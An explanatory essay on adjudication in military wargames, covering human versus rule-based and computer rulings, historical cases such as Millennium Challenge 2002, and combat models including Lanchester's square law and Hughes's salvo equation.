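# Adjudication Without Human Intervention in Wargames and in War

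## What adjudication is and how the referee came to be replaced

A wargame is a model of a conflict in which people decide what the opposing sides do and then deal with the results. Adjudication is the step that produces those results. Armed forces play wargames to train officers and to try out plans and weapons. For most of the past two centuries, an experienced officer has adjudicated them, with or without a book of rules. Rulebooks, computer simulations and, most recently, language models can also adjudicate with no person checking the outcome. Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text and can read an order in ordinary words and write a ruling on it.

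Suppose the Blue player orders a battalion to attack a bridge held by a company of Red infantry. Before play can go on, someone or something has to decide whether the Red company sees the battalion coming and at what distance, how long the battalion takes to get there, how many men each side loses, and who holds the bridge at the end. Someone or something also has to decide what to tell the players. The Blue commander might hear only that the leading company has stopped answering its radio, while the Red commander, some miles back, might hear nothing for an hour. Resupply and replacements need rulings too, and designers can overlook them, according to *Adjudication* (2020), a set of course notes from the Naval Postgraduate School. That omission matters in a game about several days, though it may not in a game about one afternoon.

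Both sides make their next decisions in the situation the ruling creates. Turnitsa (2016), in *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, adds that an adjudicator typically reports only tangible effects, such as losses or a halted march, and leaves the players to work out whether their plans are succeeding. Both sides may conclude that they are winning. A bad ruling also affects every later decision. If the adjudicator wrongly gives Blue the bridge, both sides plan their next moves with Blue across the river.

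The players are the people who make decisions for a side. The adjudicator decides outcomes and can be a person, a rulebook, a simulation or a language model. A referee is a human adjudicator; wargamers also say umpire, and often call a team of them the white cell. The *NATO Wargaming Handbook*, published by NATO Allied Command Transformation, defines a wargame as having human players who make the decisions. If an automated system makes them, the result is simulation-assisted analysis. By that definition, a game with people on both sides is still a wargame when a computer is the only adjudicator.

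### Ruling on the bridge

Wargamers classify adjudication by how much it relies on rules and how much on judgment. In *Fundamentals of War Gaming*, a textbook for officers at the US Naval War College, McHugh (1966) showed the difference by ruling on a single torpedo shot in three ways. The bridge example can show the same difference equally well.

In free adjudication the referee decides by judgment alone. For example, she might see on the map that Blue came through a wood at dawn and split the defenders' fire, and rule within a minute or so that the battalion takes the bridge and loses a tenth of its men. She can also rule on plans that few combat tables cover, such as floating engineers downstream under driftwood. But the result depends on who the referee is, and a former engineer may be biased toward that plan.

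In rigid adjudication, fixed rules settle the outcome and nobody may change it. Under the simplest rule in the Naval Postgraduate School's notes, an attacker with a three-to-one advantage wins. A battalion of three rifle companies has that advantage over a single company, so Blue takes the bridge. The wood and the dawn affect the result only if the rulebook covers them. Real rulebooks have many rules for such factors, as do combat models, the mathematical or computer representations that calculate losses and movement from forces, positions and orders.

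In semi-rigid adjudication, the rules produce a result and the referee may let it stand or change it. Suppose the Red player ordered engineers two turns ago to mine a bridge, and the rules don't cover demolition. The rules give Blue the bridge, but the referee decides that it has been blown up. If a program produced the original ruling, her decision is an override. McHugh also counts a game as semi-rigid if it splits the work, with umpires judging the ground fighting and tables supplying the effects of nuclear weapons.

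The torpedo example shows how different the motives for changing a result can be. The rules give the shot an 80 per cent chance of hitting, and the draw produces a miss. The director might award a hit anyway because the submarine captain manoeuvred well, or because the game will be better with the destroyer out of the way. The first reason is at least a judgment about submarine warfare. A hit awarded for the second reason is no evidence about submarines, so an analyst who later counts sunk destroyers needs to know why the director awarded it.

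Rigid adjudication can still be unpredictable, because a rule can call for dice. With fixed outcomes, which McHugh calls expected-value, the adjudicator uses the average. In Turnitsa's example, a naval gun fires 100 rounds, each with a one-in-four chance of hitting, and scores 25 hits every time. With random (or stochastic) outcomes, the adjudicator draws a number. The Naval Postgraduate School works through a shot with a 12 per cent chance of destroying the target, 9 per cent of immobilising it, 14 per cent of knocking out its weapons and 65 per cent of failing to put it out of action. The adjudicator lays these probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and draws a number, in this case 0.18321. It falls between 0.12 and 0.21, the range for immobilisation, so the target can no longer move.

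If the bridge attack works on average, a game with fixed outcomes will show it working every time, and nobody will find out what Blue does when it fails. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) similarly warns that referees who nudge results toward the average can easily hide how vulnerable a plan is to bad luck. With random outcomes, one roll may decide a whole game, so analysts repeat the game. McHugh describes a simulation, Carmonette, that ran the same tank battle perhaps 50 times to find the spread of losses, which was possible because no human players had to sit through it.

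Games also differ in how much each side knows. In what McHugh calls an open game, all players have complete information about each other's plans and forces but are supposed to act as if they didn't. In a closed game, each side receives only what it would probably learn in a real operation. Either kind of game can use free, rigid or semi-rigid rulings. The ruling on the bridge would be one announcement to the room in an open game, but in a closed game it would be two different reports, perhaps both incomplete, so somebody would have to keep track of what actually happened as well as what each side was told.

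Turnitsa uses "open adjudication" differently, to mean that the participants talk the outcome through among themselves. The UK Ministry of Defence calls this consensual adjudication. In one variant, the matrix game, Blue argues that an attack should succeed, Red argues that it shouldn't, and the referee turns the arguments into a probability and rolls dice.

### From Prussian dice to hidden code

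Wargames descend from enlarged forms of chess with fixed rules. The modern kind dates from 1824, when Lieutenant von Reisswitz of the Prussian artillery turned his father's game into a training tool that officers could play on a map. Each turn represented two minutes. The players wrote orders, and a referee moved the troops, placed on the map only the units that the enemy could see, and worked out losses using tables and dice. Turnitsa describes the original tables as fixed averages without dice, but McHugh's much fuller history includes dice. The combat rules were rigid, but the game already needed a person to manage the hidden troops and deal with whatever the rules left out.

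The chief of the Prussian General Staff recommended the game to the whole army, and later authors kept adding rules to it. By the 1870s many officers were tired of the rules. Wilhelm Meckel, an instructor at the war school in Hanover, complained that they stopped umpires from using their expertise and that no rulebook could cover everything that happens in battle. The casualty arithmetic slowed the game down and made little difference to what players decided. Few officers were willing to learn all the rules, which was a serious problem because the army was short of umpires. In 1875 Meckel proposed keeping the rules for the effects of fire and freeing the director from some of the others.

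A year later, General Julius von Verdy du Vernois dropped the rules, the loss tables and the dice altogether. He gave the referee little more than the space formations take up and their marching speeds, such as 80 yards a minute for fresh infantry on a good road. At that speed, a battalion a mile from our bridge arrives in 22 minutes, and the referee decides what happens there.

Prussia gave up rules partly because it could not find enough people to learn them. Free adjudication suited an army with many officers who knew both war and wargames. The US Army, scattered over small garrisons, could not count on finding such people, so Major William Livermore went back to tables in *American Kriegsspiel* (1879). He thought the rules were specific enough for players to manage without an umpire. This looks like an early proposal for a serious military game without a referee, though McHugh doubted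 that anyone could have played it successfully.

Major C. W. Raymond, who sided with Livermore, had a better argument for written rules than the shortage of umpires. He wrote in 1881 that a director who has run a few exercises finds himself following rules that he may not have noticed himself forming. The choice was therefore between rules that had stood up to practice and criticism and rules that one man had improvised. *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) records a similar point made at a 2022 forum by Pete Pellegrino, who leads adjudication at the Naval War College. He said that experts apply an internal set of rules built from experience, and that experience varies dramatically. This seems right, and it weakens the case for free adjudication somewhat, but it doesn't show that the written rules are good.

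People objected to rules on the practical ground that they were slow to apply, and machines removed that objection. In the Naval War College's games before the Second World War, three minutes of fighting often took more than thirty minutes to evaluate by hand. By 1966 the college had the Navy Electronic Warfare Simulator, a purpose-built machine that computed damage and reported it about a second after a player fired. This speed required simplifications. Aircraft in the simulator could fly at only five preset altitudes, every type of force turned at the same rate, and straight lines replaced the curves of hit probability. McHugh remarked that people were not always aware of these simplifications.

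General-purpose computers took over more of the work as they improved. At first they often only assessed the odds of an engagement and drew the random number. Later simulations such as Janus tracked movement, lines of sight, detections, engagements and damage. As the Naval Postgraduate School observes, this is in principle the old rigid Kriegsspiel, except that the players generally see only a user interface, and the rules are in the algorithms and data behind it.

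That exception is a large one. Hobbyists have played board wargames without a referee since the 1950s, and few worry about it, because both players can read the combat table and each has every reason to catch the other's mistakes. When the table is inside a computer, neither player can check it. The result also still depends on human judgment. Somebody had to decide how strong a Red company behind a river is, and the Naval Postgraduate School points out that such strength ratings only move the need for good judgment from the adjudicator to the game's designer. The designer made that decision months or years before the attack, without knowing about this bridge.

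### Three degrees of automation

Programs can decide more or less of a ruling. At the lowest degree, the program advises and a referee decides. In the bridge example, it might offer a best, a worst and a most likely result, and the referee picks one of them or something else. The UK Ministry of Defence describes spreadsheet "combat calculators" that work this way, and CSIAC's *Hybrid Adjudication*, from a US defence information centre, describes a similar scheme in which referees choose from a range of results. Even a modest program makes the referee rely more on the rules, since a number on a screen is hard to ignore.

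At the next degree, a program decides outcomes and a referee may override it. This is semi-rigid adjudication with a computer supplying the rigid part, and its value depends on how people use the override. Yanoschik, writing about US Army experiments, wanted the procedure for overriding a simulation's results to be set before the event, every change to be recorded openly, and no change to be made to influence the analysis.

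In the spring of 1942, the Japanese navy rehearsed the Midway operation in a wargame with dice and umpires. According to McHugh, an umpire following the rules found that land-based aircraft had hit the Japanese carriers nine times and sunk two. Rear Admiral Ugaki, the director, cut the hits to three and the sinkings to one, then let the sunken carrier take part in the next phase.

At the highest degree of automation, the program makes the rulings and nobody reviews them. From here on, "adjudication without human intervention" means only this. The UK Ministry of Defence recognises that some games already work this way, with all adjudication done inside the simulation. The *Wargaming Handbook* from CICDE, the French joint doctrine centre, treats arbitration as unnecessary in analytical simulations with rigid rules.

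Speed is part of the attraction of automated adjudication, as an example from the 2022 forum shows. Charles Starkey of the firm Group W had put a point-and-click game on top of STORM, a US simulation of whole campaigns. Players gave orders and the model returned results, normally after twelve simulated hours. It could simulate thirty days of ground combat in seconds, and Starkey's team ran a tournament of thirty games. At the Navy Warfare Development Command, where people adjudicate, a single move can take two weeks.

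Most large military games still have a referee, largely because players keep doing things the rules don't cover. The referee either makes the rulings with a program's advice or can overrule the program. In 2017 the UK Ministry of Defence described a human in the loop as the usual arrangement, and the American organisations at the 2022 forum mostly reported the same. Burns and colleagues report that players in one large Naval War College game submitted an average of 683 orders per move, which experts had to turn into a coherent story. Such games typically allow about two hours for adjudication on a day with two moves. Army Futures Command used written rules, kept experts on hand, and had a team of about five run the game and adjudicate.

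These categories describe what people do rather than what the manual permits. A referee who can override the program's ruling on the bridge but has 600 other orders to process that morning will probably let the ruling stand. The game has then moved up a degree without anyone deciding that it should.

Armed forces now also let machines make such judgments in real operations, including what an object is, whether it is hostile and whether a strike has worked.

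## Deciding whether a game can do without a referee

Designers have to decide early who will adjudicate, and the answer depends mostly on what the game is for. Suppose three people want to use the attack on the bridge. An instructor wants lieutenants to practise attacking a defended crossing. An analyst wants to know whether a battalion with new mortars does better than one without them. A planner wants to know what happens after Blue takes the bridge if Red has nuclear weapons and regards the river as its border. The instructor and the analyst can probably do without a referee, but the planner can't, because her game will soon depend on how allies, voters and frightened soldiers react, and nobody has a reliable table for predicting those reactions.

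Rubel's *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006) gives a more careful version of this distinction, taken from another wargamer, John Hanley, who sorted problems by what people don't know about them. Sometimes they know the odds but not the starting position, as when a navy calculates the chance that a submarine is in a particular patch of ocean. Sometimes they know the starting position but the results vary, as with dice. Sometimes the result depends on what two opponents independently choose. In the worst case, structural indeterminacy, people understand important parts of the problem too poorly to describe it in any of these ways.

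A program can calculate odds and draw random numbers, and human players can make the choices. Under structural indeterminacy, someone has to make up the missing part during the game, which is a referee's job. Rubel thinks warfare in general has this problem, so strictly speaking every wargame has it too. But he also lets designers leave out whatever a game's purpose doesn't require, and the instructor's purpose doesn't require voters.

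### What a game gains without a referee

The analyst needs the same moves to be judged the same way every time. If a referee is generous to Blue on the day it has the new mortars, the analyst can't separate the effect of the mortars from the referee's generosity, and the referee may not notice the bias. Starkey's thirty-game tournament on the STORM simulation made this kind of comparison between an expert wargamer and a person who took recommendations from an AI. Burns and colleagues report that in the first turn the expert lost 94 aircraft and the assisted player lost one. But if the AI learned its tactics inside the same simulation, part of its advantage may come from its knowledge of the simulation rather than of war.

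Referees can repeat games too. Halsey Alfa, a research group founded at the Naval War College in 2003, replays two or three scenarios of a naval war in the Pacific. Its adjudicators use spreadsheets of combat results that both teams can open. Craig Koerner, who described the work at the 2022 forum, said that some things keep working and others keep getting people killed. But repeating games this way takes a standing group of students and years of play.

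Programs are also faster, but computing time is only part of the time adjudication takes. Pellegrino said that just sorting and sequencing the players' orders can take a third of the time available for adjudication at the college. Turnitsa points out that rigid adjudication is fast only if the staff can get the orders in and the results out quickly. If officers have to type several hundred orders into a simulation by hand, this will still delay the afternoon move.

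A program's rulings also don't depend on a player's rank. Ugaki could overrule his umpire in the Midway rehearsal because he outranked him. Downes-Martin's *The Three Witches of War Gaming* warns game directors that they must manage three kinds of senior stakeholder from the design to the final report. He later chaired a working group of wargamers on the same problem. Its report, *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), borrows three warning signs from research on scientific fraud: the culprits thought they already knew the answer, they were under career pressure, and they worked in a field where nobody expected to reproduce a result exactly. The group found all three conditions in wargaming but added that this doesn't prove anyone is cheating. Automation helps with the third, since anyone who has the program, the orders and the random numbers can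 run the adjudication again.

Rerunning it would also expose honest mistakes. Rubel imagines an umpire who looks up an engagement in the wrong weapons table, so that every later decision rests on an error. In a refereed game, people may attribute the odd result to the fog of war. If a program adjudicates and keeps a log, an analyst can trace the result to the table and correct it, but only after the game, too late to change how the players reacted.

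### What it loses

The usual argument for a referee is that players do things the rules don't cover. This is a good argument when the referee knows something that the rule-writer left out, but often nobody knows what the outcome should be. Jeremy Sepinsky, who designs wargames at the research organisation CNA, asked the forum what taking down a satellite constellation does to the forces that rely on it. Koerner asked what happens when a headquarters has so much going on that it overlooks a vulnerable unit, and said that "we really don't know". A program would answer such questions with a number. A referee knows no more than the program does, but she can listen to experts argue, pick an outcome that seems plausible and tell everyone it was a guess.

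Political effects are even harder to adjudicate without a referee. Burns and colleagues note that adjudicators have few rules or tables for how information operations affect public opinion, and that one side often misses a signal the other side thought was obvious. A referee can ask the players what they meant, but human referees don't always do so. Reid Pauly, a political scientist who studies old wargames, described a Cold War game in which the players representing the Soviet Union had drafted a pre-emptive nuclear strike as a contingency. The strike went ahead although they never got the chance to give the order. The human controllers apparently didn't ask whether the players still wanted it, and someone at the forum objected that they should have, since drafting such an order is much easier than giving it. A program would have prompted the players to confirm the order only if its designer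 had foreseen the problem.

Morale poses a similar difficulty. A rule can make the Red company retreat after it loses a third of its men, but it can't easily account for the men being from the village behind them.

Finally, players want to know why they lost. Pellegrino said that they look for flaws in the reports they receive, and that some stop taking part once they decide the game is unrealistic. A referee can explain a ruling and even change it. This advantage is smaller in the college's large games, because the adjudicators and the players may never meet.

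### The adjudicator as a player

Downes-Martin (2013) says in *Adjudication* that adjudicators are the dominant players in a wargame, and that the common view of them as neutral officials, like tennis umpires, is mistaken.

Unlike a tennis umpire, who only calls where the ball landed, a wargame adjudicator creates events that later moves build on. Blue takes the bridge because the adjudicator says so, and Red responds by committing its reserve. The adjudicator decides that the reserve arrives late, and Blue pushes on to the next town. An analyst who records the players' decisions will write that Blue exploited its success, but the adjudicator created that success.

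When combat is well understood, data limit what the adjudicator can plausibly decide, so the adjudicator's dominance does little harm. Downes-Martin thinks the common methods fail on new operational or strategic problems, such as information warfare or a regional nuclear conflict, and when the aim is to explore a situation rather than to educate officers about a familiar one. The adjudicator's opinions then replace the missing data. He also blames designers for making the players' decisions the game's primary output. If adjudicators are players, a record of Blue's and Red's decisions omits the most influential ones.

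Some of Downes-Martin's colleagues at the college teach nearly the opposite. Pellegrino told the forum that anyone who concentrates on adjudication output instead of player decisions is watching "the wrong ball". That advice is sound if any plausible ruling would have led the players into much the same discussion. Nobody knows whether this is true in an exploratory game, so Downes-Martin seems to have the better argument there.

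Automation shifts influence from the dominant player to whoever wrote the rules and chose the data. *Wargame Pathologies*, which came out of discussions between CNA and the Naval War College, lists the scenario, the database, the models and the rules as separate places where a game can fail, and all four remain in a game without a referee. Someone who wants the new mortars to look good can enter a generous hit rate months before the game, and few people will notice.

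Still, the rule-writer has less influence than a referee. He can't see who is losing, so he can't rescue a favourite plan during the game. If he discloses his assumptions, an outsider can examine them beforehand. But he also can't fix a rule that turns out to be silly during play.

The 2017 working group's advice needs some adjustment for games without a referee. The group wanted to keep a game's sponsor, the person or office that commissions it, from adjudicating, but it also listed written rules approved by the sponsor as one mark of a good game. These recommendations fit together well enough when a referee decides how the rules apply. If the rules alone determine the result, a sponsor who approves them has more or less approved the rulings, so the group's proposal for an independent board to review the data, assumptions and adjudication matters much more.

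### Millennium Challenge 2002

Human control can also ruin a game, and the best-known example is Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million American event with more than 13,500 participants. U.S. Joint Forces Command ran it in July and August 2002 to assess Rapid Decisive Operations, a concept for winning wars quickly. The concept drew on effects-based operations, which combine force with diplomatic, economic and other pressure, and on operational net assessment, which pools intelligence on the enemy as a whole system to predict its reactions. The organisers linked 42 simulations and combined them with real troops at nine sites.

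Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red, playing a rogue general in a Middle Eastern state in a scenario set in 2007. He was already wary. According to War on the Rocks, he had objected when the command told Congress that a 2001 experiment had corroborated its concepts, and he had been promised that the next one would be honest free play.

Blue opened by sending Red a list of demands with a deadline. Red's commander, Van Riper, concluded that Blue would attack whatever he did, so he struck first. He sent his most sensitive messages by courier and signaled aircraft with lights, which left Blue little to intercept. Missiles from commercial ships and radio-silent aircraft overwhelmed the Blue fleet. Jones's *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* reports that nineteen ships, including the aircraft carrier, sank within ten minutes.

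The control group restored most of the ships Blue had lost. Van Riper (2002), in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, which the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024, compares the group's ruling with that of a retired naval officer who had thirty years' experience of surface warfare. The officer counted major warships and four amphibious ships among the losses. The control group ruled that Blue had lost four ships, none of which were major warships or amphibious ships. Van Riper wrote that the group had worked backwards from the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF to continue the exercise".

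From 29 July the exercise director sent orders to Van Riper's chief of staff instead of to Van Riper. One order was for Red's air-defence units to switch on their radars and absorb Blue's strikes. If that didn't work, controllers were to turn the systems off. Under new rules for the night shift, only Blue could start a fight. The director refused Van Riper permission to use nerve agent against an invasion of the mainland. When Blue couldn't gather enough force to take four disputed islands, the control group had Red script a surrender on two of them. Blue also failed to find the Red commander in the simulation, so controllers supplied his location every day until his scheduled death on 9 August. Van Riper concluded that the result had been "preordained" from 31 July at the latest, and that the event could count only as training.

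The organisers replied at a press briefing in September, transcribed in the Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). General William Kernan, who headed the command, agreed that the fleet had sunk but gave two reasons to distrust the result. The real ships had to stay in narrow training lanes near the coast, and the software moved the simulated fleet to match, which put it much closer in than the Navy would normally fight. The ships' simulated defences had also begun shooting at civilian traffic, so the staff had switched them off.

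Kernan's main defence was that Van Riper had judged an experiment as if it were an exercise. The transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours and the whole event had about 17 days, so nobody could wait for a chemical cloud to clear. *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories* (Garamone, 2002) had described the event as an experiment before it began, so Kernan didn't invent this defence afterwards. But he had also promised in advance that it would be free play and that Red could win. At the briefing he said he wished he hadn't used the phrase. He also denied that his staff had preconceived anything, which is hard to reconcile with a scripted surrender.

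It is still unclear how many ships Blue should have lost. Van Riper's expert revised his count after learning that Blue's missiles couldn't shoot down air-launched ones, and removed a single cruiser. That correction doesn't address the fleet's position. Other errors favoured Blue, which fired far more missile interceptors of a future type than the United States expected to own by 2007. Without a referee, the simulation's faulty ruling would have stood and hundreds of troops would have had no battle to join, so restoring the fleet was reasonable. The defence analyst Micah Zenko, otherwise an admirer of Van Riper's report, made much the same point to Jones.

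Rubel observes that when a game contains real staffs using real communications, their work is actual command and control, so it can yield evidence even if the battle is artificial. On this view Kernan was entitled to report that a commander had planned operations from an aircraft with more than 400 people on the network. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experiments, also drew a useful lesson from the sinking: Blue's staff, using the new intelligence method, had no warning of an attack that the controllers could see coming. But the play after the sinking couldn't show that Rapid Decisive Operations would beat an enemy who was trying to win. Kernan held back effects-based operations and operational net assessment as unready, but in its final report his command still called the event the "most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". That description seems indefensible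 for anything that depended on Red's resistance after 29 July.

A ban on overriding the simulation would have left much of the later interference possible, because it worked through Red's orders and positions, which are inputs to the simulation. Even when nobody can overrule the program, people can still influence the outcome through its inputs, for example by ordering one side to surrender.

### The dispute at the Naval War College

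More recently, wargamers at the Naval War College have come under pressure to computerise. Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar, who all work in its War Gaming Department, summarise the complaints in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (2025). Critics think the department's methods haven't evolved and ignore modern data science, and that models and algorithmic adjudication would make its results more valid. Colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School have felt the same pressure.

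Compton and colleagues reply that wargames are for studying how people decide, not for predicting who wins. More precise combat results therefore add little in most games, and may do harm. A person who rules that a carrier survives a missile salvo can give reasons and hear objections, but people tend to accept a model's answer without question, which is called automation bias. The model's assumptions about future war are often speculative and hard to find in the code. Players may also start trying to beat the machine. If programmers have to specify how thousands of enemy ships and aircraft behave, commanders may learn to defeat the programmers' idea of the enemy and change real plans accordingly.

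The last worry is the strongest, because a player can't easily tell a good tactic from a quirk of the software. The argument from transparency is weaker, because a referee can give reasons but may not know all the rules she is following, as Raymond and Pellegrino both noticed. The article also cites the college's games between the world wars as proof that simple methods work, but evaluating the fighting by hand was slow and complicated, even if the games used model ships on a floor.

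In practice the sides disagree less than they seem to. Compton and colleagues are willing to run simulations before a game to give adjudicators probabilities, and to let models calculate which sensors can see what, since that is mostly physics. They object to letting the program combine these results and determine the outcome. They are probably right about the exploratory games that their department runs. Their argument is much weaker when an analyst wants to compare two kinds of mortar over a thousand battles.

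Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, similarly doubts that a language model will ever run a matrix game as a professional does. Most of her reasons, such as that a model doesn't hold grudges or forget as people do, concern language models as players and have little bearing on their rulings.

### Matching the method to the purpose

The table gives a starting point for each purpose. A game with several purposes may need different adjudicators for different parts.

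| Purpose | Degree of automation | What would show the choice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training in well-understood combat | The program rules without review; an instructor discusses the results afterwards | Trainees win with tricks that work only in the software |
| Comparing forces or plans over many runs | The program rules without review, and nobody changes a result between runs | The better option changes when an analyst alters a doubtful input, or players keep making moves the rules can't represent |
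| Testing staff procedures and communications | The program rules on combat; a director may reset the situation and records each change | Someone cites the battle's outcome as evidence that a concept works |
| Exploring a problem without data | A referee rules, with programs advising on matters such as sensor range; analysts record her decisions along with the players' | A second referee, given the same moves, sends the game somewhere quite different, and the findings don't survive |

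## Letting rules and combat models decide

A program that decides outcomes without human review has to turn a player's order into a result by following steps someone wrote beforehand. A single missile fired near the bridge illustrates most of these steps. The numbers are only illustrative, but simulations that track individual vehicles work much like this.

The Blue player orders four armoured vehicles down the road to the bridge. The program needs a route, a speed and a rule about when to open fire, so a person or a language model has to translate an order such as "get there quickly but stay out of the village" into these. The program then moves the vehicles in short steps, say ten seconds at a time, slowing them on slopes and in mud. At each step it checks whether anything blocks the view between each vehicle and each Red missile team. If the view is clear, it draws a random number to decide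 whether the team notices the vehicle.

Suppose a team notices the leading vehicle at 1,800 metres. The program checks that the team has a missile left, that the vehicle is in range and that Red's orders allow the team to fire. The missile has a 60 per cent chance of hitting at that distance. The program draws 0.41, which counts as a hit. A second table gives a hit a 50 per cent chance of destroying this kind of vehicle, a 30 per cent chance of immobilising it and a 20 per cent chance of doing nothing important. The next draw is 0.72, which falls in the range for immobilisation, so the vehicle stops. The program takes one missile away from Red and gives the other Blue vehicles a chance to spot the launch. Before starting the next ten-second step, it tells Blue's commander that a vehicle has stopped and that somebody saw a flash on the far bank, and tells Red's commander only that the missile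 hit something.

Small errors in the data multiply along this chain. If the team has a 70 per cent chance of noticing a vehicle in time, its chance of destroying it is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21 per cent. If all three estimates are 10 per cent too high, the result is about a third too high for every such shot in the game.

Detection probably deserves more attention in combat models than missile performance. Hanley (2017), in *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm*, a critique of the Pentagon's campaign simulations, cites Barry Watts's research on American air losses in Korea and Vietnam, which found that 80 to 90 per cent of the pilots shot down by enemy aircraft did not see the attacker in time to react. A simulation with excellent data on radars and missiles could still get these fights wrong if it assumed that both pilots knew they were in a fight.

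### Tables, equations and single vehicles

Few games need to follow every missile. The simplest alternative is a results table, in which the adjudicator finds the row for the weapon or the odds, rolls a die and reads off the losses. According to Burns and colleagues, the figures in Halsey Alfa's spreadsheets come from exercises, weapons tests, intelligence assessments, campaign studies and a book of results from the group's own earlier games. The last source is a little worrying because if an early game used too high a figure for some missile, later games may reuse the figure and appear to confirm it.

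Other programs calculate losses for whole forces with equations. The Joint Theater Level Simulation (JTLS), which headquarters staffs use in exercises, works mainly at the level of units. The US Air Force's Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling (AFSIM) is more detailed and can represent individual aircraft, sensors and missiles.

STORM, the campaign simulation behind Starkey's thirty-game tournament, mixes these methods. It covers air, space, sea and land, along with weather, supply and maintenance. For shots at aircraft and ships, it uses tables of kill probabilities. For ground combat, it uses results from a more detailed model. Analysts first run that model through a notional 48-hour battle, record which weapons destroyed what and how much ammunition they used, and turn the results into coefficients. STORM then applies the coefficients to whichever brigades meet in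 the game. This makes it fast, but the coefficients describe only one set of conditions. If the notional battle took place in open country, they may not predict the results of an attack across a river well.

More computing power would not free designers from such shortcuts. Hanley repeats a calculation by the mathematician Bernard Koopman, who counted the possible states of a battle in which any unit may engage any enemy unit and either succeed or fail. With three units a side there are 2³⁶ states, or about 69 billion. Hanley then imagines a computer that fills the universe with proton-sized processors and runs for the age of the universe. It could work through all the states of a battle with just under twelve units a side. This overstates the difficulty somewhat, because a simulation can sample the states without visiting all of them, but someone still has to decide which details to leave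 out.

Combat models often simplify by assuming that only the present situation matters. A Red company that has just lost thirty of its hundred men then fights exactly like a fresh company of seventy. The model leaves out what the company has learnt about Blue's tactics and any fear caused by its losses.

### Lanchester's square law

The best-known equations for whole forces come from Frederick Lanchester, who published them in 1916. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, gives a short derivation. Let B and R be the numbers of Blue and Red units still fighting. Let b be the number of Red units that one Blue unit destroys in an hour, and r the number of Blue units that one Red unit destroys. Everyone can see the enemy, aims at a particular target and moves on to another when that one is gone. Each side then loses units at a rate that depends only on how many enemies are shooting at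 it:

dB/dt = −rR

dR/dt = −bB

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and gives dB/dR = rR/bB. Rearranging gives bB dB = rR dR, and integrating both sides gives

bB² − rR² = constant.

This quantity stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive, Red runs out of units first. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because each extra unit both adds fire and gives the enemy another target.

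Suppose 100 Blue units fight 80 Red units of equal quality. The constant is 100² − 80², or 3,600. When the last Red unit is destroyed, B² must equal 3,600, so Blue has 60 units left. It has lost 40 units and destroyed 80. For the two sides to destroy each other and draw, each Red unit would have to be 100²/80², or about 1.56, times as effective as a Blue one.

Suppose an analyst has to estimate how good Red's troops are. If she chooses 1.5, Blue wins with 20 units left, but if she chooses 1.6, Red wins with 12 left. A difference of about 7 per cent decides the battle, and few people would trust any estimate of troop quality to be that accurate.

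How the forces meet matters at least as much. If Blue's 100 units have to arrive in two groups of 50, perhaps because the road to the bridge is narrow, Red's 80 destroy the first group and have 62 left, then destroy the second and have 37 left. MacKay draws the traditional lesson that commanders should almost never divide their forces. To adjudicate the battle, a person or a program has to decide whether Blue's units fight together, and this decision can reverse the result.

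The square law also assumes aimed fire. If both sides shell an area without seeing their targets, a larger force in the same area takes more hits, and strength is proportional to numbers rather than to their square. 100 units against 80 then leaves 20 survivors instead of 60. Hanley points out that choosing between these laws amounts to choosing how the two sides command and fight. A player who sees only the losses probably won't realise that anyone made this choice.

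MacKay describes another mistake, which analysts make with mixed forces. They count a tank as, say, 30 soldiers, so 1,000 troops with 20 tanks become 1,600 units, and then they square that total to calculate the force's strength. This treats the tanks' quality as if it were extra numbers. The correct strength is 1,600 multiplied by the 1,020 units actually present, so squaring 1,600 overstates it by more than half.

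Real battles fit these equations badly. Researchers who fitted them to Kursk and the Ardennes, two large battles of the Second World War, got widely varying exponents. MacKay concludes that such models help little in predicting a particular battle, although he likes them for teaching. He also suspects that a battle simple enough to fit the square law would be too bloody for anyone to keep good records. Working simulations use more elaborate versions, such as the Bonder-Farrell theory that the National Academies mention, but these need even more data. The square law is a reasonable way to make larger forces win by plausible margins in a training game, but it is weak evidence that they would win a war.

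### Missile salvos

Lanchester's equations assume continuous fire. Modern warships fire a limited number of missiles in a burst, and a burst can end the fight. Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, therefore counts the missiles that get through a single salvo. Suppose A ships each fire α well-aimed missiles at B ships. Each defender shoots down b₃ missiles and needs b₁ hits to put it out of action. The number of defenders that the salvo puts out of action is

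ΔB = (αA − b₃B) / b₁.

A second equation of the same form gives the attackers' losses from the return salvo.

Suppose 16 missiles are fired at four ships, and two hits put a ship out of action. If each ship shoots down four missiles, none get through. If each shoots down three, four get through and two ships are out of action. If each shoots down two, eight get through and all four ships are out of action. A difference of two missiles per ship therefore decides whether the attack does no damage or disables the whole fleet, and few navies have much wartime experience from which to estimate how many missiles their ships would stop.

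A ship can be out of action without being sunk. Hughes estimates that sinking a ship takes two to four times as much ordnance as knocking out its weapons. The difference hardly matters in a game that covers one afternoon, since neither a disabled ship nor a sunk one can shoot, but it does matter in a game that covers several months, because a disabled ship may be repaired and return.

The equation also shows the effect of switching off the Blue fleet's simulated defences, as the staff of Millennium Challenge 2002 had done. That amounts to setting b₃ to zero, and sixteen missiles would then score enough hits to put eight such ships out of action.

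Hughes used the model to compare ship designs. He measured each exchange by dividing the fraction of its force that one side lost by the fraction the other side lost, and found that having more ships was consistently the greatest advantage. If one fleet has twice as many ships, each enemy ship needs twice the striking power, twice the defences and twice the ability to absorb hits to stay level. He also found that results become less stable as ships' firepower outgrows their ability to survive hits.

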